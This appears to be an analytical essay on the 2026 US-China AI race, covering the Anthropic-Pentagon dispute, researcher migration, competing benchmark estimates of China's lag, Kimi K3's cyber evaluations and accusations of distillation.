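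In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon were negotiating a revised contract. Anthropic wanted it to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance within the United States or for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the model for all lawful purposes. Neither gave way, and the administration cancelled Anthropic's government contracts and designated the company a "supply-chain risk". Nolan (2026) explains in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that the designation is meant to stop adversaries from sabotaging American military systems, and that the government had previously applied it only to foreign companies. Anthropic responded with two lawsuits.

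Defence officials told Axios that they did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or rush autonomous weapons into use. They objected to a private company dictating how the government could use AI for national security, particularly during a technological race with China. Their dealings with Anthropic had also made them worry that, at critical moments, the company might question how its technology was being used. Anthropic denied that it would.

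Much of this argument would hold even if China did not exist, although the race with China adds a reason to avoid delay. Voters can remove a government and courts can restrain it, but neither can easily do the same to a company's executives. An army that relies on a supplier's model has good reason to settle any disagreement before an operation begins. If every supplier wrote its own exceptions, commanders would have to remember which model they were allowed to use for each task.

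Anthropic's supporters could reply that "all lawful purposes" protects people only as far as the law does, and lawmakers may not have considered the surveillance that AI makes possible. A company is also normally free to decide what it sells. The Pentagon's reasons seem strong enough to justify looking for another supplier, but they are weaker grounds for applying a label designed for foreign saboteurs, since Anthropic had stated its conditions openly.

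The dispute shows that someone can fear China and still refuse to serve the state on the state's terms. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons only weeks earlier, and hardly anyone in the industry had argued more insistently that the United States must stay ahead. Yet he gave up government business rather than drop the two conditions. Amodei would look highly motivated by the threat if urgency were measured by support for export controls, but almost indifferent to it if urgency were measured by compliance with the Pentagon.

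Sam Altman's position was less clear. He wrote in a memo to staff that OpenAI had the same red lines as Anthropic, that the military would need AI, and that OpenAI would seek a deal consistent with its principles. The company's ideas for enforcing the limits included keeping its models in the cloud, away from weapons, and having researchers with security clearances monitor how the military used them. OpenAI reached a deal hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. According to Nolan, it seemed to have accepted the terms that Anthropic had refused. Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater".

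### The letter, the brief and a resignation

Before the talks ended, staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their own executives to refuse the two uses that Anthropic had refused. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reported more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI on the first evening. By March 10 the total was nearly 900.

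Google's parent company had almost 200,000 employees and OpenAI fewer than 10,000, so the signatories were about 0.4% of the combined workforce. That figure understates support among researchers, because most people at Google don't build AI models. The other 99.6% didn't necessarily agree with the Pentagon, since some will not have seen the letter and others may have kept quiet to protect their careers, although the organisers verified signatures and let people sign anonymously.

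We can't tell from this letter what its signatories thought about China. Someone could consider the Chinese threat grave and still not want an American government to use AI for mass surveillance at home. The signatories also asked for much less than the Google employees of 2018, who wanted their company out of Project Maven. Technology workers may have become more accepting of military work since then, perhaps partly because of China, or they may have asked for what they thought they could get. Google had dropped its ban on using AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025, so a demand for no military work at all would have had little chance.

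The fear the letter does mention is of other American companies. It says the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and asks the two to stand together so that officials couldn't use their commercial rivalry to get what they wanted. OpenAI's deal soon afterwards suggests that the letter was right about the danger. A company that turned down the Pentagon's terms could expect a competitor to take the contract, however far behind China was.

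On March 9, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief in support of Anthropic's case. They appealed to national rivalry, arguing that punishing a leading American AI company would harm the country's "industrial and scientific competitiveness". The officials had also started from the premise that the United States needs to stay ahead, but concluded that Anthropic should give way.

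If the employees meant this sincerely, it shows that threat-based motivation can lead people to resist their government as well as to help it. But a court brief is written to persuade, and the easiest criticism to make of an administration that talks constantly about winning is that it is hurting its own side. The employees might have chosen the argument for that reason while caring mostly about surveillance and weapons. They signed in a personal capacity and under their own names, so it is fairly certain that they opposed the designation, but their signatures don't show which of their reasons mattered most to them.

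Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics at OpenAI since November 2024, went further and resigned over the company's deal with the Pentagon. Kalinowski wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Kalinowski was objecting to two uses and a hurried decision, which is compatible with supporting military AI in general. Few people resign for reasons they don't hold, so the resignation is clearer evidence of motive than any signature. But Nolan could name only this one departure, and Kalinowski worked on hardware rather than language models.

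The estimates available in February and March 2026 mostly put China half a year or more behind. Researchers who followed them had less reason to fear China than at the time of R1, and could refuse the Pentagon at less apparent risk to their country. The same people might have answered differently if a Chinese model had just taken the lead, so their responses do not prove that the threat from China doesn't move researchers. A fair test would need a similar demand from the Pentagon at a time of real alarm about China.

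### Researchers from China

An appeal to beat China could also drive some researchers away, a possibility not considered so far. Many of the best AI researchers in the United States grew up in China, and a recruiter who describes their country of birth as the enemy may have trouble persuading them.

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) covers 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, one of the most selective in AI. Of those working at American institutions, 27% had taken their first degree in China and 31% in the United States. The sample included 100 people with Chinese first degrees who worked at American institutions, of whom 87 were still at American institutions six years later, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere.

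Much happened in those six years that might have driven them out. Visa renewals took months, prosecutors charged several Chinese scientists in cases that later collapsed, and border officials searched researchers' phones and laptops. In a 2021 survey of university researchers in all fields who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Yet most of the AI researchers stayed, so hostility between the two governments didn't cause a general exodus of established researchers.

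The situation is different for newcomers. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, traced more than 10,000 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025. It found that 41% worked in China, up from 27% three years earlier, and 34% in the United States, down from 46%. Of those whose first degree was from China, 69% worked there, up from 57%.

The change looks like a flight from America, but about half of it has a simpler cause. People with Chinese first degrees made up 46% of these elite researchers in 2022 and 57% in 2025. Multiplying by the proportion who worked in China gives their share of the whole field:

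2022: 46% × 57% ≈ 26%

2025: 57% × 69% ≈ 39%

If the proportion working in China had stayed at 57%, the 2025 figure would have been about 32%. So roughly six of the 13 points came from the growing number of Chinese graduates in the field, and seven from a larger share of them working in China. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, notes that the researchers reported their own career histories, and conference papers are weak evidence about the staff of companies that now publish less.

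Movement between the two countries still heavily favoured the United States. For every researcher of American origin working in China, 30 of Chinese origin worked in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. The share of researchers in the United States with Chinese first degrees had nevertheless risen by four percentage points.

The Carnegie Endowment offers two likely reasons why more people stay in China: the country's AI industry has plenty of jobs, and tighter American visa rules keep graduate students out. Talk of rivalry may have helped produce those rules, though Carnegie does not list it as a reason. According to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), the Trump administration has also proposed a fee of $103,265 for new H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners, while China has introduced a visa for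 scientists and offered generous research grants.

Some government appeals exclude these researchers. In mid-2026 the Pentagon launched a recruiting campaign called War Force, for engineers who would deploy frontier AI and other technology within military units. In its notice, OPM promised "a more lethal United States military" and limited applications to US citizens who could obtain a security clearance. Requiring a clearance is reasonable for secret work, but these limits prevent Chinese doctoral students at American universities from applying, whatever they think of the campaign, so we could not infer anything about their loyalties from a low number of applications.

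China's progress attracted researchers who could choose where to work. In KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, Matt Sheehan says that five or ten years ago anyone who wanted to do the best AI research had to come to the United States, but that by 2025 China offered many such opportunities. A doctoral student in Texas told KrASIA that about 70% of the AI researchers around them were staying in America and 30% were going back. This is one person's impression, but it suggests a higher rate of return than among the 100 established researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed.

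A narrower gap might therefore persuade some Americans to work for the Pentagon while making a career in Beijing more appealing to a Chinese graduate in California. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who went back, completed a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

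## April and May 2026: why one measure said parity and another eight months

In spring 2026, two estimates of how far China was behind the United States in AI differed widely. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, concluded that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7%. The institute published the report on April 13 (MeriTalk, 2026). Eighteen days later, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's newly released V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

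Most people probably saw these figures in the news. In China, Caixin Global (2026) reported that the gap had largely closed, and Rogelberg (2026) wrote in Fortune that China had nearly closed it. After CAISI's evaluation came out, The Decoder reported the opposite in *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

Stanford HAI and CAISI both based their estimates on test results, but they compared different models on different tasks and reported the results in different units. When both are expressed in months, the estimates are much closer than the headlines suggest.

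### Users' votes and the 2.7%

Stanford HAI took its figure from Chatbot Arena, now called just Arena, which turns users' votes between pairs of answers into scores. If d is the difference between two models' scores, the usual formula for scores of this kind is:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In March 2026 the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. With a 39-point difference, users would prefer the American model's answer in about 56% of comparisons.

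The 2.7% is 39 divided by 1,464, and it means very little, because only differences between scores affect the win rate and the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the win rates would stay the same, but the American lead would shrink to 39/2,464, or 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 points would raise it to 8.4%. Stanford HAI gives the lead of the best closed model over the best open-weight one as both 3.3% and 3.4%, apparently because it divided the same 49 points by the higher score once and the lower score once.

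Changes in the number of points are more informative. In February 2025, R1 was five points behind OpenAI's o1, which implies that o1 would win 50.7% of the time against it. On this measure, the gap that Stanford HAI described as closed had grown from 5 points to 39 in thirteen months. That description makes sense compared with 2023, when the American lead was much larger, but someone who read only the headline could easily think that China had also gained ground since R1.

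Stanford HAI also has doubts about Arena, citing research that suggests a high ranking may partly reflect adaptation to the website, because companies can test model variants there and train on its data.

### How CAISI estimates ability

CAISI adapted a method called item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

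p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if its ability is one unit above the difficulty and 27% if it is one unit below. Arena's formula has the same form but compares the model with a second model instead of a task.

CAISI can't observe θ or δ directly, so it estimates them from a table of how each model did on each task, looking for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table. A computer typically does this by guessing values, calculating how probable they make the actual results, and adjusting them until the fit stops improving. Because the method estimates difficulty as well as ability, it can compare models that took different tests. Solving 60% of a hard set of tasks implies a higher ability than solving 60% of an easy set.

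This is the simplest version of the method, and it assumes that all tasks separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply. CAISI chose it because it was simple and predicted results well. According to scaling01, Epoch AI's index also estimates a slope for each benchmark, or how quickly scores rise with ability.

CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, nine of which it reports for V4. It gave equal weight to five domains and to each benchmark within a domain, so a benchmark that is alone in its domain counts for a fifth of the total. The weights below count only the nine reported for V4.

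| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 20% | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 20% | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (software engineering) | 10% | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 10% | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience (natural sciences) | 10% | 79% | 72% | 74% |
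| GPQA Diamond (natural sciences) | 10% | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 6.7% | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 6.7% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 6.7% | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Estimated ability, in CAISI's points | | 1,260 | 999 | 800 |

Two of these tests are not public. PortBench, which CAISI built, tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The ARC Prize Foundation does not publish the ARC-AGI-2 tasks that CAISI used, though a few outside parties may have seen them. Keeping tests private reduces the risk of contamination, in which a model's training data includes the questions and answers, so its score reflects memory as well as ability.

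CAISI converts abilities to a points scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4, which multiplies the odds by:

3^(460/200) ≈ 12.5

On a task that V4 solves half the time, V4's odds of success are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds on that task are 12.5 to 1, so it succeeds about 93% of the time.

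GPT-5.5 does not reach 93% on the three hardest tests in the table, where V4 gets between 32% and 46%, because a benchmark mixes tasks of very different difficulty. If V4 had a 2% chance of solving a third of the tasks on a test, a 50% chance on another third and a 98% chance on the rest, it would average 50%. Multiplying the odds by 12.5 would raise these chances to 20%, 93% and almost 100%, so GPT-5.5 would average only 71%. The same multiplier adds less to a very low or very high chance than to one near 50%.

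### From points to months

CAISI estimates the lag by plotting the scores of the leading American models against their release dates and fitting a trend line, then doing the same for Chinese models. The vertical distance between the lines is the score gap, and the horizontal distance is the lag. CAISI finds that American models tend to lead by about eight months. V4's own score also implies a lag of about eight months, since V4 performs about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

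American companies took about eight and a half months to get from GPT-5's level to GPT-5.5's, gaining roughly 54 points a month. At that rate, CAISI's margin of error for V4's score, 28 points either way, equals only about half a month of progress. The choice of tests could change the estimated gap much more.

Arena scores can be converted to months in the same way. The best American score rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month, so a 39-point gap equals about five months. This estimate is rough because it assumes steady progress between the two dates, but it suggests that Stanford HAI's data are compatible with a lag of several months. In months, the findings "effectively closed" and "eight months behind" are closer than they sound, at about five and about eight.

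Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. Stanford HAI's data ended in March, before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek released V4 in the same week of April. On CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 was 199 points ahead of V4, so it would solve about 75% of the tasks that V4 solves half the time. GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.6 made up more than half of its 460-point lead over V4.

The tasks also matter. Arena's users ask whatever they like, and many of their questions are presumably easy enough for both models. Suppose two models answer 85% of questions equally well, so that votes on those split evenly, while the American model wins 90% of the votes on the remaining, harder questions. Its overall win rate is:

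0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.56

That is the win rate in Stanford HAI's comparison. These proportions are invented, but they show that a model can be far ahead on difficult work and barely ahead in the average vote. Near parity may be the right description for a business choosing a chatbot, but someone worried about cyberattacks has more reason to look at the difficult security tasks, where V4's score was less than half of GPT-5.5's.

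### Objections to CAISI's estimate

The most specific criticism came from Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of the newsletter Interconnects. They attribute the large gap in points to three tests: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The table supports this, since GPT-5.5 beat V4 by an average of 35 percentage points on these three and by four on the other six. The three tests have half the total weight, and their real influence is probably greater, because the mathematics tests are so easy for both models that they barely distinguish them.

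CAISI replies that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not choose them for their results. This rules out the worst kind of selection, but it doesn't show that the benchmarks are a fair sample of what AI can do. CAISI already knew from its September 2025 tests that DeepSeek was weakest in cybersecurity and software engineering, so it could have committed in advance to a set that would put DeepSeek well behind. There is no sign that it did so, and both domains would belong in almost any government's evaluation. Still, giving cybersecurity the same weight as all of mathematics is a judgement, and different weights would have produced a different estimate of the lag.

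Another weakness of the cybersecurity score is that CAISI ran only some of the benchmark's 285 challenges on V4 and used its statistical model to estimate the overall result. That is a reasonable way to fill a gap, but this test has a fifth of the weight.

Brand and Lambert also object to the way CAISI, like Epoch, runs its tests. For coding tasks, models get basic tools and a fixed token budget, whereas programmers use them inside products such as Claude Code, which companies also use in training. They mention that developers have used AI to move Bun, a large programming tool, from one language to another, work that would still seem impossible judging by benchmarks with simple set-ups. CAISI uses the same set-up for every model so that results are comparable. Better tools would presumably raise American scores too, so nobody knows whether they would narrow the gap or widen it. Brand thinks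 open models are closer to closed ones than Lambert does.

A more technical doubt is that CAISI had only 35 models, while exam boards can fit these formulas to thousands of students. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations under 18,000 conditions, in which some fitting methods gave unreliable rankings when the models were few or their abilities were unevenly spread. CAISI's margins of error may therefore be too narrow, although the error would have to be very large to erase a 460-point lead.

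Outsiders can't check the private tests for mistakes, and they have to trust an American agency's assessment of a Chinese product. The Decoder writes that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI's official tasks do include assessing "adversary AI systems", and it describes itself as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI.

It is less clear which way such an agenda would push the results. An administration that wants companies to avoid Chinese models, or wants credit for its export controls, would like DeepSeek to look weak, while an agency that wants a larger budget for studying China would like it to look strong. CAISI also published findings that favour DeepSeek. It called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and reported that V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests. It also found V4 cheaper than a comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on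 five of seven benchmarks, which an agency trying to make DeepSeek look weak would be unlikely to publicise.

### DeepSeek's own results

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares V4 with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which came out in February or March. V4 scored 93.5% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, ahead of Gemini's 91.7%, and its rating of 3,206 in Codeforces programming contests was the highest of the models compared. But it was well behind Gemini on factual questions (57.9% against 75.6%) and on the difficult mathematics test Apex (38.3% against 60.9%).

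CAISI summarises these results as putting V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. But *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the model's reasoning fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested that it trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". So the actual disagreement between DeepSeek and CAISI was over whether V4 trailed by three to six months or by eight.

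DeepSeek and CAISI got similar results on the tests they both used. DeepSeek reported 90.1% on GPQA Diamond, and CAISI reproduced this result to check that it was running the model properly. On SWE-Bench Verified, V4 scored 80.6% in DeepSeek's report and 74% in CAISI's, while Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% and 79%. V4's larger drop in CAISI's set-up might mean that DeepSeek had tuned its own tools to suit V4, or that CAISI's tools suited V4 badly.

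Most of the disagreement came from tests that DeepSeek had left out. A few days before V4's release, Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, offered a possible explanation. He presumed that Chinese companies focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do because they want to be seen as close behind the leaders. Their models do well on tests whose tasks the companies can imitate in training, and much worse on a few unusual ones such as ARC-AGI-2. Lambert still considers the models strong, and thinks it would be naive to credit their results to overfitting alone.

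He also warns that a single figure for the gap doesn't show which abilities the models have. The focus of benchmarks changes every 12 to 18 months, and there is little evidence yet about newer uses such as accounting, law and healthcare, where he expects open models to struggle. A model could therefore catch up on today's tests just as the leaders move on to something else.

The estimates from that spring look less contradictory when all of them are in months:

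| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | V4 with the frontier in reasoning | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models with best closed models, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Stanford HAI, converted from Arena points | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview with Claude Opus 4.6 | about 5 months |
| CAISI | V4 with the American frontier | about 8 months |

Epoch's row does not strictly compare countries, but the strongest open-weight model in its data at the time was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, between GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025), so it was five to six and a half months behind.

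### Which estimate to use in the test

The test of threat-based motivation is whether researchers' urgency changes when the estimate of the gap does. But in spring 2026, credible sources gave different estimates. A researcher who already felt that the United States was in a desperate race could cite Stanford, while one who thought the fear was exaggerated could cite the government's own scientists.

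This can distort b, the effect of perceived threat on urgency, in either direction. Suppose half of researchers go by Arena and half by CAISI, and each responds strongly to the figure they believe. Someone who compares everybody's urgency with CAISI's estimate will find a weak relationship and conclude that researchers don't care much about China. But if researchers choose the figure that suits the urgency they already feel, those who fear China most will quote the smallest lag. The relationship will then look strong even if the estimates have had no effect on anyone's urgency.

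Experts who agree on the lag can still disagree about the threat. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire and Jessica Brandt both put the American lead at about seven months, which is also Epoch AI's average since 2023. McGuire thought V4 showed that export controls were working and wanted to close their loopholes so that the lead would grow to years. Brandt wanted sanctions on companies that engage in distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A third contributor, Michael Horowitz, agreed that the United States was ahead but thought it mattered more who puts AI to use fastest, a contest in which a cheap second-best model could do very well.

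McGuire argued that V4's shortcomings were a reason to tighten export controls, whereas Dario Amodei had written in January 2025 that R1's success made the controls more important. Both arguments may be sound, but a person who accepts both would support stronger controls whether DeepSeek did well or badly.

According to McGuire, the reaction to V4 was more muted than the reaction to R1. This is consistent with alarm following the estimates, since V4 was further from the frontier than R1 had been in mathematics. But people had also had fifteen months to get used to good Chinese models, and V4 was not clearly the best of them, because Moonshot and Zhipu had released comparable models in the same month. The muted reaction could therefore mean that V4 was less of a threat or that people were used to such models.

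It helps somewhat to follow a single index over time instead of comparing different indexes, which differ less on the direction of change than on the size of the gap. From R1 to spring 2026, the American lead grew on Arena and, in Brand and Lambert's reading, on CAISI's scale. They found that the gap between open and closed models on Epoch's index had stayed at roughly three to seven months, and The Decoder found the American lead fairly steady on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. None of these indexes clearly showed China closer to the frontier than it had been in early 2025, so a researcher who became more alarmed about China in April 2026 was probably not responding to a change in the measurements.

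A survey could deal with the rest of the problem by asking researchers, before the next big Chinese release, which index they trust, and then measuring whether their urgency changes with that index. Choosing in advance, as CAISI did with its benchmarks, would stop them from picking the most convenient number afterwards.

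## July to December 2026: Kimi K3 and the second round of alarm

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Within days, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* called America's commanding lead in advanced AI "gone". For more than a year, most estimates had put China several months behind. Anyone whose urgency follows the estimates should have been about as alarmed by K3 as they had been by R1.

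### What the tests of K3 found

The claim that the lead was gone relied mainly on users' votes on Arena. K3 beat the newest American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). In Arena's general text ranking, it finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40% less. Moonshot also promised to make the model available for anyone to download by July 27.

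Moonshot's own claims were more modest. *Import AI 465*, an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, quotes the company as saying that K3's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and Sol. Clark thought China was starting to close the gap at the frontier, but some brittleness in K3 made him suspect that Moonshot had tuned it to the usual benchmarks. Of the two indexes that scaling01 compared, one put K3 about one and a half months behind and the other about five months.

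People in Washington seem to have heard mostly the more alarming version. Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the US lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks for the first time, after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. Some experts had put the lead at three years or more in late 2022. Ryan Fedasiuk, who studies the competition at the American Enterprise Institute, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

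On July 23 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI released a joint assessment of K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It used two main tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scores how far the model gets, from causing a crash to running arbitrary code. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Some decimals in the scores below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

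| Test | Leading American models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| ExploitBench, flaws that gave full control | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, average steps completed | 28.5 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), had been the best open-weight model at these tasks in June. K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished it in six and seven.

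The institutes called these results preliminary, and they based their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. They switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the models' maximum ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so someone with ordinary access might get more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, responded that the report showed K3 still trailed America's leading models and that the United States continued to lead in frontier AI. The report covered only cyberattacks, so Lutnick was generalising from a narrow test, much as Axios had done with Arena. K3 may well have been close to the frontier in building websites but far behind it in cyberattacks.

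Estimates in months came from tests of slightly older models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older, although UK AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests. The institute also warned that open models might not repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that two American models had made in April.

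The American government's estimate moved in the same direction. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated July 8, rates the model as similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. That is a lag of about six months, down from the eight CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The gap seems to have narrowed before K3 came out.

Some of this improvement may have come from a change in the tests. CAISI's listed benchmarks for GLM-5.2 do not include ARC-AGI-2, the abstract reasoning test on which V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 percentage points. Dropping that test would make almost any Chinese model look closer to US models.

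### Whether a copier can overtake

American companies and officials explained China's progress by saying that Chinese companies were distilling American models. OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this. Anthropic later accused Moonshot and other companies of using millions of exchanges with advanced American models as training data, according to Axios. After K3's release, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training it on Fable's best outputs and of having access to export-controlled Nvidia chips. In September, the American government publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale.

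AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how distillation works. For a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. Distillation is legal and common in other countries too, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

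People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. The Reuters documents show that distillation is widespread, but the projects they describe mostly trained smaller models, so they are weak evidence about a model as large as K3. OpenAI and Anthropic also have a commercial reason to accuse their cheapest rivals of copying.

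Fable 5 came out in June, so Moonshot had less than seven weeks to collect its answers and train K3 on them, as it is accused of doing. That might be enough time to improve the last stages of K3's training, but it probably can't account for most of the model's ability. Moonshot could have used older American models for longer.

The Decoder suggests that distillation would explain why K3 was strong in general but weak at cyberattacks. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so a company that trained on Claude's answers would collect few examples of them. This is plausible for K3 but doesn't fit GLM-5.2, which CAISI assessed as about six months behind overall but only about four months behind in cyber ability. A model trained on filtered answers should be further behind in cyber ability than overall. Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 to popular benchmarks, which would explain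 its uneven results without distillation.

This dispute matters because the lag alone doesn't show whether a follower can advance without the leader. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some index, a follower scores 80, and both gain 5 points a month. The follower is four months behind. If the leader then pauses for a year, the follower reaches 100 after four months. A follower that can only copy stops there, because it has nothing better to copy, but one that gains through its own research finishes the year at 140.

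Two researchers who agree on every published estimate could rationally feel quite different degrees of urgency about China. One who believes that Chinese companies mostly copy can think China very unlikely to get a decisive technology first, even when the lag is a few weeks, while one who thinks highly of their engineers may be worried even when the lag is six months.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, make a similar distinction. They divide the abilities of Chinese models into those that come from China's own chips, talent and data, and those derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. They argue that the important question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. Answering it requires knowing how much each part contributes, and outsiders can only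 guess.

A developer that copies others' models can do harm without taking the lead, because a shorter lag gives defenders less time before attackers can download a model with today's best cyber abilities. China also has sources of progress that don't depend on American models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, points out that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, and that dozens of Chinese companies now build competitive models.

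### From 3% to nine months

The estimates that attracted most attention in the autumn came from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, which apparently uses LiveBench, a ranking that combines several kinds of test. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the score gap averaged 10% to 15% over the preceding year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the gap was about 3% by early October.

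The percentage gap can shrink without China catching up. Suppose the American model's odds of solving any task are always twice those of the Chinese model. If the Chinese model solves 50% of the tasks on a test, the American one solves 67%, a gap of 17 points. If both improve until the Chinese model solves 90%, the American one solves 95%, and the gap falls to 5 points because the test has become too easy to separate them. New and harder questions can correct for this, so the fall from 15% to 3% probably reflects some real progress as well.

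Other estimates that autumn depended a good deal on who made them. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told China Daily that the lag was two to three months. Clark said in October that it was six months to a year, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic联合创始人：中国AI落后西方半年 他们的模型太蠢了* (2026). In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Lambert (2026) discussed the gap with a researcher from Epoch AI, and both stressed their uncertainty about where AI was heading.

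By late November, OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation of their models, and on November 19 a new American rule began to require licences before Chinese companies could use large numbers of advanced American chips in foreign data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Z.ai had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because of the safeguards against distillation. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to foreign computing power.

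These delays are better evidence for the importance of distillation than the accusations were. If answers from American models had contributed little, blocking them would not have held up a flagship model. But the evidence is one anonymous person's account of one company, and a shortage of chips may also have contributed to the delays.

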